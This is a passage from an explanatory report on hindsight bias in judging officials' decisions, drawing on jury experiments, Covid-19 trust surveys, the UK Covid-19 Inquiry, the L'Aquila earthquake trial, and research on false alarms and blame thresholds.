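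Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Hal Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. When participants were first made to write down one piece of evidence for each diagnosis, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

Lowe and Reckers used a similar method with members of a jury pool in Arizona, who rated the work of auditors whose client had later gone bankrupt. The average rating was 4.91 among people who didn't know about the bankruptcy and 2.97 among those who did. Another group knew about the bankruptcy but also considered ways the company might have survived, estimated how likely these were and added one of their own. Their average was 4.21, so the exercise removed almost two-thirds of the gap.

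The judge's request in the Duluth experiment may have had no visible effect because he asked jurors to think of other possible outcomes but did not make them write any down, and some jurors may have ignored him. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form with space to list such outcomes.

Thinking of alternatives can also go wrong. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people for no more than two or three. People who try to list ten find it difficult, and may take the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened. People can also overcorrect. In a study by Nario and Branscombe, explaining one alternative outcome removed the bias, but people who explained several rated the real outcome as less likely than did people who had never heard of it.

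The kind of alternative people imagine also affects hindsight bias. Imagining that the river might have stayed low makes a flood seem less inevitable. But imagining that everyone would have lived if officials had checked the upstream gauge offers a satisfying explanation of the disaster, and Roese and Vohs report that thoughts of this kind increase hindsight bias. Inquiries mostly consider the second kind of alternative, because their job is to find out what should change.

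A mock-trial experiment by Stallard and Worthington (1998) complicates the finding that warning people against hindsight doesn't work. The defendants were judged negligent by 29% of mock jurors who didn't know the outcome and 57% of those who did. The figure was only 37% among jurors who knew the outcome but also heard the defence lawyer's closing speech urge them not to second-guess the defendants or be "Monday-morning quarterbacks". Peters thinks the speech worked because it appealed to fairness, while Stallard and Worthington think it made other outcomes easier to imagine. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that such speeches would work in cases about recklessness. The Duluth experiment could have missed a reduction of 20 points, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

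Experience does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. In a study of physicians and medical students by Neal Dawson and colleagues, 30% of those who didn't know the correct diagnosis ranked it first. Among those who knew it and tried to ignore it, 50% said they would have ranked it first. Hastie and Viscusi argue that experts are less biased than other people, as judges were in the railway case. An early review that combined many studies supported this view, but Roese and Vohs report that a larger one in 2004 found no relationship between expertise and the size of the bias.

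### Peters's caution about the law

Some legal scholars have proposed changing the law to protect defendants from hindsight bias, for example by requiring stronger proof of negligence. Peters, a law professor, thinks this is premature. He argues that biases in favour of defendants may already offset hindsight bias, that real trials may weaken it, and that courts should first try changes that favour neither side.

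The balancing argument is stronger for the legal system as a whole than for any one defendant. Many injured people never sue, and jurors are often suspicious of those who do, which may keep the total amount that defendants pay from being too high. But this doesn't help a careful defendant who loses in court because the accident looks obvious in hindsight. The argument is weaker still for officials facing the press or a public inquiry after a disaster, because people can blame them without filing a lawsuit or proving negligence.

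Peters has a better case that experiments can't show how large the bias is in real trials. Jurors hear far more evidence than participants in a study, discuss it with each other and know that their verdict matters. The railway experiment gives him some support, since participants acting as jurors were slightly less biased. Lempert, a law professor, made a similar objection to Hastie and Viscusi's conclusions about juries, because their participants did not deliberate. Hastie and Viscusi agree that this is a reason for caution, but cite research suggesting that discussion is unlikely to remove a strong bias that most members of a group share. Kamin and Rachlinski add that most lawsuits settle before trial, so individual lawyers and clients, rather than juries, usually judge how strong a case is. The evidence therefore supports Peters's doubts about the size of the bias in court much better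 than it supports the idea that trials eliminate it.

Peters wants courts to test even-handed changes, such as splitting a trial so that jurors decide who was at fault before they hear how badly the victim suffered. In a study of mock trials, defendants won more often when the trial was split, but the plaintiffs who won received more money. Splitting a trial would help little after a public disaster, because everyone already knows what happened.

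Jeffrey Rachlinski has proposed avoiding the problem by judging people against a standard that existed before the accident, such as the normal practice in their industry. A town could do the same by publishing its evacuation threshold in advance. An inquiry would then only need to establish what probability officials had been given and whether they followed the rule. Peters fears that relying on industry practice would favour defendants, and Learned Hand warned in another case that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A published threshold can also be wrong. If the town by the river had published a threshold of 30% instead of 5%, officials who waited at 20% would have followed a rule that was bad even before the river rose.

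## Hindsight in judging governments: Covid-19 and the L'Aquila trial

On 15 March 2020, when the United States had about 3,600 confirmed cases of Covid-19 and 68 confirmed deaths, Herz, Kistler and colleagues asked Americans what the government should do about the virus (*Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*, 2022). They surveyed the same people again a month later, when the first wave was at its peak and the death toll had passed 28,000. Because they had everyone's earlier answers, they could measure hindsight bias about a real emergency among citizens who were already judging their government's response.

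### What people remembered wanting

The first survey had four questions. Two were about social distancing, nationwide and in the worst-affected states, with options ranging from no restrictions to a lockdown that confined people to their homes. The third was about travel, and the fourth asked whether the government's measures so far were too strict or too lax. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (least restrictive) to 1 (most restrictive) and averaged them.

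In mid-April, 813 people completed the second survey. The researchers excluded eight whose personal details did not match across the two surveys, leaving 805. Participants tried to recall their March answers, earning 25 cents for each one they got right. They also chose the policies they now thought the government should have adopted in March.

On average, participants had originally wanted restrictions of 0.61 and now thought 0.76 would have been right. They remembered having wanted 0.70, about 60% of the way from their old view to their new one.

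Herz and colleagues measured each person's bias as how much closer their remembered answer was to their new view than their original answer had been. Someone who wanted 0.6 in March, favours 0.8 in April and remembers having said 0.7 scores 0.1. A person with a perfect memory scores 0, and the average score was 0.12.

The change from 0.61 to 0.76 isn't a bias in itself, because people had learned a lot in a month and could reasonably wish that the government had done more. Their mistake was to think they had wanted nearly as much at the time. Someone who makes this mistake may conclude that the government missed a danger that ordinary people could see.

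### Did the bias reduce trust in the government?

Both surveys also asked how much of the time people could trust the federal government to do what is right, with four possible answers. Between March and April, 21% of participants lowered their answer and 8% raised it. People with more hindsight bias tended to lose more trust, but the correlation was only −0.09. The correlation also doesn't show that hindsight bias reduced trust, since people who have lost faith in a government may be more inclined to think they knew better all along.

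To test for a causal effect, Herz and colleagues randomly varied the order of the questions in April. One group gave its current view and then tried to recall its March answers, while the other did the reverse. Stating a new opinion makes an old one harder to recall, so the first group should have shown more hindsight bias. Its average score was indeed 36% higher, at 0.145 compared with 0.106. Trust also fell further in that group, by roughly 0.17 points on the four-point scale compared with 0.09, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations.

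The researchers then used instrumental variables to estimate how much hindsight bias affects trust. The order of the questions was random, so if it affected trust only by changing hindsight bias, dividing the extra loss of trust by the extra bias gives the effect of the bias. The extra loss was about 0.08 points and the extra bias about 0.04, so one full unit of bias would lower trust by about two points. Few people's scores come near a full unit. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation in hindsight bias lowered trust by 0.63 standard deviations.

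That is a substantial effect, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a full unit of bias runs from a loss of 0.05 points to a loss of 6.29. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and another test of whether the question order affected trust gave 0.099. The order is also a weak instrument. It changed the bias only slightly, and the estimate is unstable because it is divided by that small, uncertain change. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 9.8, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. An ordinary regression put the loss at 0.30 points, about a seventh as much. Herz and colleagues think this regression understates the effect, partly because errors in measuring the bias affect it more.

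The calculation also relies on the untestable assumption that thinking first about what the government should have done does not directly lower trust. If it does, the method wrongly attributes that loss to hindsight bias. Herz and colleagues make a reasonable case against some alternative explanations. Both groups answered both sets of questions before rating their trust. The group that lost more trust had just recalled its March views, which were milder than its current ones, so if the latest question had the most influence, that group should have been more lenient.

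Herz and colleagues did not register their plan in advance because they had to act quickly when the outbreak began. This makes it harder to rule out that a borderline result depended on choices they made during the analysis. The group that gave its current view first also happened to include fewer Republicans, although the result held when the researchers took party into account. The evidence is strong that people misremembered their own views, but only suggestive that this reduced their trust.

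### Party loyalty and pandemic results

Hindsight bias can't explain every distorted memory of a crisis. *Partisanship in a Pandemic* (Snow and Evans, 2024) uses survey data from over 6,000 British respondents, including their party preferences from before the pandemic. Supporters of the governing party remembered its handling of the pandemic more favourably a year later than they had rated it at the time. If knowing the death toll had been the only influence, they should have judged its handling more harshly in retrospect.

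Snow and Evans also reminded some respondents of Britain's high death toll and others of its successful vaccination programme. Government supporters held the government less responsible than opposition supporters did, even when reminded of the deaths. Opposition supporters were less likely to take the vaccination programme into account unless they were reminded of it. Britain is a hard place to find such effects because both main parties supported lockdowns and vaccination.

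Snow and Evans acknowledge that people may have had good reason to revise their views. A successful vaccination programme, for example, is some evidence that the government had prepared well a year earlier. But supporters of different parties drew on different evidence. An official's reputation after a disaster may therefore depend on which party was in power as well as on how foreseeable the disaster seems in hindsight.

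Voters also care about more than deaths. *Governing in the face of a global crisis* (Duch, Loewen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 22,147 people in 16 countries. Each participant read roughly eight descriptions of imaginary governments with randomly chosen features and decided whether they would re-elect each government. Performance on both health and the economy affected their choices, in much the same way across countries.

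These findings aren't evidence of hindsight bias, because voters can reasonably treat results as a sign of competence. But they limit how much of the public's reaction hindsight bias can explain. People may turn against a government because they dislike the results, without misremembering what they or the government knew. The findings also suggest that voters won't necessarily overlook a high economic cost, even when the government's policy saves lives.

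### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry and the first lockdown

A public inquiry, unlike voters, can examine documents and question witnesses before it reaches a judgment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on political decisions, the *Module 2 Report*, in November 2025. In it, the inquiry's chair, the former judge Baroness Hallett, summed up the response of the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as "too little, too late".

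According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the first mandatory lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020, should have begun a week earlier. Modelling suggested that the earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Inquiry also found that the lockdown might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if the governments had introduced milder restrictions before 16 March. It rejected the criticism that imposing the lockdown was wrong.

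A fair judgment of the timing depends on when officials learned how serious the situation was. Much of their information came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes SAGE's work in detail, and a submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) on behalf of England's chief medical officer covers its advice in early March. *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, by the BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, summarises the Inquiry's findings about the following days.

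| Date in 2020 | What officials knew or did |
|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE held its first precautionary meeting |
| 5 March | SAGE advised the government to plan for behavioural and social restrictions |
| 12 March | Containment had failed, but scientific advisers did not know how widely the virus had spread |
| 13 March | It was clear that there were several times more cases than previously estimated |
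| 16 March | The UK government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance |
| 23 March | The mandatory lockdown began |

The Inquiry's preferred date, 16 March, was three days after the estimate of cases changed. Officials also had other reasons for alarm by then. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a note from that weekend with the words "WE ARE NOT READY", and projections of more than 100,000 deaths. The Inquiry's criticism of the final week therefore doesn't depend on anything officials learned only afterwards. Three days is very little time to shut down a country, but Hallett found that the governments had not planned for a lockdown, which they could have done much earlier.

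Criticism of decisions before 13 March needs more care. Pym reports that the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. It would be unfair to criticise him using infection figures that nobody had yet. But the UK was testing too little to know how far the virus had spread, so the low number of confirmed cases was poor evidence that waiting was safe. A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also argued that the UK could have recognised the danger sooner.

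Hallett also called February 2020 a "lost month". By then, scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that China had far more serious cases than it officially reported. In the governments' own reasonable worst-case scenario, up to 80% of the population would catch it. These facts did not show that a lockdown was needed in February. But expanding testing and making plans would have cost far less than a lockdown, so by the cost-loss model, a much smaller chance of disaster would have justified them.

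### How the Inquiry dealt with hindsight

Hallett acknowledged that ministers had faced extreme pressure, had initially lacked data and had often had no good option. She wrote that judging what was reasonable required putting their decisions "into proper context". That is the right standard, but notes and minutes from the time guard against hindsight bias better than good intentions do. In the American survey, people misremembered more when they first said what the government should have done, so it may help an inquiry to use these records to establish what officials knew before discussing what they ought to have done.

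The Inquiry could also compare four governments that faced the same virus. In autumn 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, and cases there did not peak as high as in the rest of the UK. Population differences or luck may explain some of that gap, but the comparison shows that another policy was available at the time.

The Inquiry also criticised decisions that turned out relatively well, which is another sign that it did not judge only by results. The Omicron variant, which arrived in late 2021, was less severe than earlier variants, and vaccines gave people some protection. Hallett still criticised the governments for having no detailed plan for a variant that could escape immunity, because the consequences could have been disastrous.

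Other statements came closer to judging by results. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023* (2023), a speaker at the opening hearing called the number of deaths the marker against which the response "must be judged". But a dangerous virus can kill many people even when a government makes good decisions. Hallett called the arrival of a more transmissible variant in late 2020 "entirely foreseeable". Scientists could foresee that such a variant might appear, but not that it would emerge in Kent that autumn. Her criticism that governments kept planning to relax restrictions at Christmas is easier to defend, because cases were already rising rapidly.

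### The argument over 23,000 deaths

Most of the criticism concerned the number of deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) quotes Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. Hallett's wording was cautious. She said that the delay "may have cost lives" and that the evidence suggested the 48% figure. The complaint applies better to the Inquiry's summary, which states that modelling shows there "would have been" about 23,000 fewer deaths.

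A critic in UnHerd (2025) argued that the figure wasn't credible, because a large review of studies had found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. But if infections double every week, starting the same lockdown a week earlier means there are half as many infections at the start, which should lead to roughly half as many deaths.

This calculation assumes that the lockdown stopped the growth. If people's own caution and the advice of 16 March caused most of the slowdown, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives. An average across many countries can't show how much the lockdown contributed in England, and estimating this with a model requires assumptions about how people would otherwise have behaved. The 23,000 figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that officials had strong warnings by mid-March.

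The figure is also a poor measure of how good the decision was, because nobody had it in March 2020. If the projections available then gave officials good reason to act on 16 March, waiting was a mistake even if the delay turned out to cause far fewer than 23,000 deaths.

The political journalist Rachel Cunliffe (2025), in *How the Covid Inquiry forgot the children*, compared the report to a Rorschach test because it seemed to confirm whatever people already thought about the pandemic or the Inquiry. The Institute for Government thought that many of the mistakes were already well known, and that the Inquiry had missed a chance to explain how governments should organise their decisions in future crises.

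### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

An earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila early on 6 April 2009, killing 309 people and leading to criminal convictions. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a laboratory technician had alarmed residents by predicting a major earthquake from measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, the national civil protection department met members of its Major Risks Commission, a group of expert advisers, in the city to discuss the tremors.

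In October 2012, a court found seven men who had taken part in the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving residents incomplete and contradictory information that wrongly reassured them. Many scientists thought the court was punishing the men for failing to predict an earthquake, but the prosecutors accepted that earthquakes are unpredictable.

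Much of the case concerned a television interview that Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, gave shortly before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Relatives of the victims testified that local families traditionally went outside after a strong tremor. Two noticeable tremors came in the hours before the earthquake, and the relatives said some victims had stayed indoors because officials had reassured them.

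In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientific experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It held him, not the experts, responsible for his reassuring statement. Italy's highest court upheld this decision a year later.

Officials knew before the earthquake that L'Aquila was in a dangerous area and that an earthquake had devastated the city in 1703. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a similar earthquake was unlikely in the near future but could not be ruled out. Research on other parts of Italy had found that only about 2% of medium-sized shocks during a series of tremors were followed by a major earthquake within days. Seismologists had no good reason to think that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. Officials learned only from the earthquake that these tremors were leading up to a disaster, and which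 buildings would collapse.

A risk of around 2% might not justify evacuating a city for weeks, but a much lower risk can justify a family spending a night outside after a strong tremor, because that is only a minor inconvenience. Officials could therefore have been right not to order an evacuation and still wrong to tell residents that there was no danger. De Bernardinis's statement would have been just as misleading if no earthquake had followed.

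The outcome did affect the legal consequences, because a manslaughter charge requires a death. The prosecutors also had to show that the reassurance had changed what people did, which meant relying on survivors' memories of the victims' habits and of conversations about the risk. These accounts may well have been accurate, but the survivors gave them knowing that staying indoors had been fatal, which could have made the victims' habit of going outside seem firmer, or the interview more decisive, than it had been at the time.

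## False alarms and prevented disasters: judging officials who acted

The L'Aquila defendants went on trial because a disaster occurred. When officials take protective measures and no disaster follows, people see the expense and disruption those measures caused, but often not the harm they prevented.

After an evacuation, people can see whether the river flooded. But when officials act to prevent a disaster, it may be unclear whether it would have happened. If a regulator shuts a chemical plant after a warning and the plant doesn't explode, the shutdown may have saved the neighbourhood, or the plant may have been safe all along. If regulators shut 100 plants, each with an 8% chance of exploding, they will prevent about eight explosions, but nobody can say which eight. All 100 owners can claim that their plant would not have exploded, and about 92 of them will be right.

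Evidence of the danger sometimes turns up later, as when inspectors find a cracked valve or a similar plant that stayed open blows up. Without such evidence, people rely on their memory of how dangerous the situation seemed at the time, and that memory is unreliable.

### How danger shrinks in memory

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans how likely various terror-related events, such as being injured in an attack, were over the next 12 months (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) reports a national sample's views a year later. People's views of the risk had changed in line with their experience, but they did not notice the change. After a year without another attack on that scale, they remembered seeing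 less danger than they had reported at the time.

An intensive procedure failed to restore people's earlier perspective. Emotions also affected what people remembered. Participants whom the researchers made afraid gave higher estimates of both past and future risks, while those made angry gave lower ones. If anger about a wasteful precaution works the same way, the people most annoyed by a false alarm may be the most likely to forget how serious the warning was. In Medical News Today (2005), Fischhoff advised citizens to judge past decisions from historical records instead of their own memories.

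Memories of danger can fade even when nobody doubts the danger was real. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* describes a field study and two laboratory experiments on failed terrorist attacks. As time passed, people thought the attack had come less close to succeeding and saw less risk of similar attacks.

### A government blamed either way

Li and Zhou (2020), in *A Model of Crisis Management*, study a government that knows the public will judge it in this way. In their model, a crisis is either severe or mild. The government knows that it is severe, but the public is unsure and doesn't believe that the government knows any better. The government chooses between heavy and light intervention. A mild crisis ends well either way. A severe one ends well with probability q_h under heavy intervention and a lower probability, q_l, under light intervention.

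Heavy intervention costs the public an extra c, measured as a fraction of the loss from a bad outcome. It is worthwhile if the probability that the crisis is severe is at least c/(q_h − q_l). This is the cost-loss model's decision threshold, with the loss reduced to the part that heavy intervention is expected to prevent.

The public judges the policy after seeing the result. If things go badly, everyone learns that the crisis was severe. If things go well, people think a severe crisis less likely than before. After a heavy intervention that ends well, the probability they assign to a severe crisis falls from μ to μq_h/(μq_h + 1 − μ), where q_h is the probability that a heavy intervention works in a severe crisis.

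Suppose heavy intervention contains a severe crisis 90% of the time and light intervention 30% of the time, and that c is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If the public initially puts the chance of a severe crisis at 40%, the government faces these prospects:

| | Crisis contained | Crisis out of control | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy intervention** | 90%: people think it overreacted | 10%: people approve | 10% |
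| **Light intervention** | 30%: people approve | 70%: people think it did too little | 30% |

The government wins approval for heavy intervention only if the intervention fails. A government that cares only about approval will therefore choose light intervention, even though it knows disaster will probably follow. It would choose heavy intervention if light intervention worked less than 10% of the time, because the risk of blame for doing too little would then be greater.

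Most of the disapproval in this example comes from the public's initial distrust. A successful heavy intervention lowers the public's estimate only from 40% to 37.5%, and it was already below the 50% threshold. Success can turn people against the policy only if their initial estimate was between 50% and about 53%. If heavy intervention always worked, people would learn nothing about the crisis's severity from a good result, because it would follow whether the crisis was severe or mild. These officials would gain more from convincing people of the danger beforehand than from a better result.

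A government's heavy intervention can be more likely to win approval when the same crisis later reaches a second country. Suppose the second country's public starts with the same beliefs as the first's. If the first country contains the crisis, people in the second become more relaxed, and their government chooses light intervention, which fails 70% of the time. If it fails, the first country's public learns that the danger was real. With the numbers above, the first government's chance of approval for heavy intervention rises from 10% to 73%, which gives it good reason to intervene heavily. Li and Zhou conclude that countries hit later may handle a crisis worse, despite having more information.

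This result is theoretical and depends on how people judge governments. Li and Zhou link the public's use of its updated belief to hindsight bias, but add that judging this way can be reasonable when people are deciding whether a policy should continue. They also assume that people learn nothing from the government's decision to act, though they report similar results when they relax this assumption.

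Their historical evidence is that Americans did not fault Woodrow Wilson for his failures in the 1918 influenza pandemic or Dwight Eisenhower for his poor response in 1957, but widely ridiculed Gerald Ford in 1976 for his campaign against a new strain that proved less deadly than expected. Three presidents over six decades are a weak basis for a general rule, since expectations of the federal government changed greatly in that time. Ford's vaccination campaign also stopped early after some recipients developed a rare nerve disorder, so critics could point to harm as well as unnecessary expense.

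### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency plans. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, and the estimates were close to zero.

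Yet preparedness seems to have been worth far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra dollar spent on it reduced disaster damage by $7.37 over the next election cycle, and by about $15 once later years are included. The first figure is uncertain, with a standard error compatible with values from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average for projects the government funded, and the best project it rejected might have saved less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

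Only relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, was followed by more votes, so voters may have been responding to money they received themselves. Voters may fail to reward preparedness partly because they can't see the damage it prevented, but this would not explain why they also failed to reward relief work that everyone could see, such as clearing debris. Impatience seems a weaker explanation, because voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term.

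Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Participants also said how likely they would be to re-elect imaginary governors who had or had not increased each kind of spending, and were told that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Governors gained 3.3 times as much support from spending more on prevention as from spending more on relief.

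Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendum results. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82% of state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Only 11 referendums were devoted to preparedness, and some of those followed a recent disaster.

Both sets of findings can be true. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while real voters seldom hear about a levee until it fails. Healy and Malhotra measured election results, which can't show whether voters disliked prevention or didn't know about it.

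Neither study concerns a decision to escalate on a particular warning. Someone may want more spent on flood defences and still resent being evacuated for a flood that never came. The survey participants also judged spending in general, without learning that it had proved unnecessary. Olsen's Danish participants did learn the outcome and still rated action above inaction, but the policymakers in his study were dealing with an existing problem.

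### What false alarms cost in later compliance

Officials often worry that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. They should count this loss of compliance in C, as a practical drawback of escalating. Blame is a separate matter because it is a judgment about the people who gave the last warning. Residents can stop responding to sirens without blaming anyone, or demand a resignation and still evacuate next time.

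LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether false alarms reduce compliance in a game about icy roads. According to *Insurance Journal's How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance (2015)*, 354 students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Some students received recommendations from a computer.

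When the computer followed the 20% threshold, it recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of these were false alarms (64%). A more cautious version recommended salting 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). Students who used the cautious version trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions, though LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate.

However, the extra recommendations were also bad advice, because they came on nights when the chance of freezing was too low to justify the cost. The students may have lost trust because the adviser was wasteful, rather than because sound warnings had proved unnecessary. Reducing false alarms slightly below the 64% level made no significant difference to compliance or decisions, and reducing them too far made decisions worse. Including the probability of freezing in the forecast helped students more than reducing the number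 of false alarms did.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, with other factors held constant. This effect was about as large as the effect of earlier warnings. Simmons and Sutter conclude that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

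Casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) provides more direct evidence from a telephone survey of 804 people, conducted within weeks of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. The study estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower when the share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher.

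People's impressions of how often false alarms happened did not predict their behaviour. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale where 1 meant "never", although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. If people don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how they learn from them to ignore warnings. They may learn without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behaviour. Only 11% of the households that the researchers tried to reach took part, which is another reason for caution. Trainor and colleagues note that many earlier studies, including work on hurricanes and floods, did not find that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

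The interviews by Trainor and colleagues are more useful for separating compliance from blame. When asked what a false alarm was, 41% of people described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that had no good basis, and some of them spoke of mistakes or even lies. Many people evidently distinguish between bad luck and bad judgment without being asked to. But people who defined false alarms as reasonable warnings were not significantly more likely to take protective action than people who defined them as baseless ones.

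Explaining a false alarm might do more to protect an official's reputation than to make people obey the next warning. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open to keep people's trust.

A moderate loss of compliance would also have little effect on the right decision. Suppose repeated false alarms have led a tenth of the town by the river to ignore evacuation orders. An evacuation would then prevent a loss of 180 units instead of 200. Even if evacuating still caused a loss of 10 units, the threshold would rise only from 5% to 5.6%, and officials should still evacuate on an 8% warning. They would have more reason to hold back if each false alarm made many more people ignore orders, or if warnings came so often that small losses of compliance added up.

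### H1N1 in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been criticized both for raising false alarms and for acting too late. In April 2009, it declared the spread of a new H1N1 influenza virus an international emergency, and in June it declared a pandemic. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and several governments had bought far more vaccine than they needed. In 2010, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of unjustified fear and wasted public money. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's decision.

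The official review committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence. It said that critics should judge WHO by what it knew at the time. It also found faults that did not depend on how the pandemic turned out. WHO had no consistent way to describe a pandemic's severity, and it had kept the names of its emergency advisers secret.

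H1N1 had spread around the world, and WHO defined a pandemic by how far a virus had spread, so it was not a false alarm in the strict sense. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and researchers later estimated that the true number was in the hundreds of thousands. The dispute was about severity, and the response to a mild pandemic can look excessive even when it was justified.

WHO was criticised for acting too late in the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Guinea reported an outbreak in March, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable and that warnings in May and June should have led to a stronger response.

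The panel based its criticism on good evidence from before August, not just the final death toll. The case against WHO is weaker for March and April. Every earlier Ebola outbreak had ended with fewer than 500 known cases, and a declaration could do harm by prompting other countries to restrict travel and trade. If WHO had declared an emergency in April and the outbreak had died out like the others, critics could have accused it of overreacting again.

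The two cases can't show which error people blame more, because the diseases, the evidence and the costs of acting all differed. So did the criticism. Opponents of the H1N1 response accused WHO of wasting money and serving private interests, while the Ebola panel accused WHO of failing to protect people who then died.

### Comparing blame for the two errors

A fair comparison would ask people to judge two officials who faced the same odds, one who raised a false alarm and another who missed a warning. None of the studies described so far does this with officials. McGraw and colleagues asked only about blame for attacks the government had failed to stop.

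Baron and Hershey's gamble is the closest parallel to an official's choice between acting and waiting. Taking the certain $200 is like paying for protection, and gambling on $300 is like waiting. On average, students still approved of taking the $200 when the gamble would have won, but they disapproved of gambling when it lost. They judged needless caution much less harshly than a risk that went wrong, even though the odds were the same and the gamble was worth more on average.

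This pattern would favour officials who escalate, but the comparison has limits. The cautious man still went home with $200, while the gambler got nothing. Neither decision harmed anyone else, whereas a false alarm can cost thousands of people their wages or force them out of their homes.

An experiment about officials could avoid some of these problems by setting the chance of a flood at exactly 5%, the town's threshold, where evacuating and waiting are equally good decisions. One group of participants would judge officials who evacuated before a dry week, and another would judge officials who waited before a flood. Two more groups would judge the lucky officials, who evacuated before a flood or waited through a dry week. Comparing the four groups would show how much of the blame depended on the officials' choice and how much on whether a flood came.

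## How expected blame changes the decision to escalate

Officials can foresee much of the blame that would follow a false alarm or a missed warning, and may weigh it before they decide. A short calculation shows how this could change their threshold for escalating.

Let F be the blame an official expects for a false alarm and M the blame for a missed warning. Suppose nobody blames the official for evacuating before a flood, or for waiting when the river stays low. If the chance of a flood is p, evacuating brings an average blame of (1 − p) × F and waiting brings p × M. Evacuating therefore exposes the official to less blame on average when p is greater than F/(F + M).

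The same formula works for public warnings if the public's losses replace blame. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) applies it to an imaginary river town whose residents say how bad each kind of error would be. When the river rises above 3 metres, it floods a low road. Residents think a missed warning of this is as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for warning them is a 50% chance that the river will rise that high. Above 6 metres, the water cuts off a third of the town. Residents think a missed warning of this is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 20%.

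In the town where an evacuation causes a loss of 10 units and a flood causes a loss of 200, a false alarm wastes 10 units, while a missed warning loses 190 more than an evacuation would have. If blame is proportional to these avoidable losses, M is 19 times F, and the official's threshold is 1/20, or 5%, which is also the right threshold for the public. Fear of blame therefore does no damage as long as people blame the two errors in that proportion.

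| How people assign blame | F | M | Official's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to avoidable losses | 1 | 19 | 5% |
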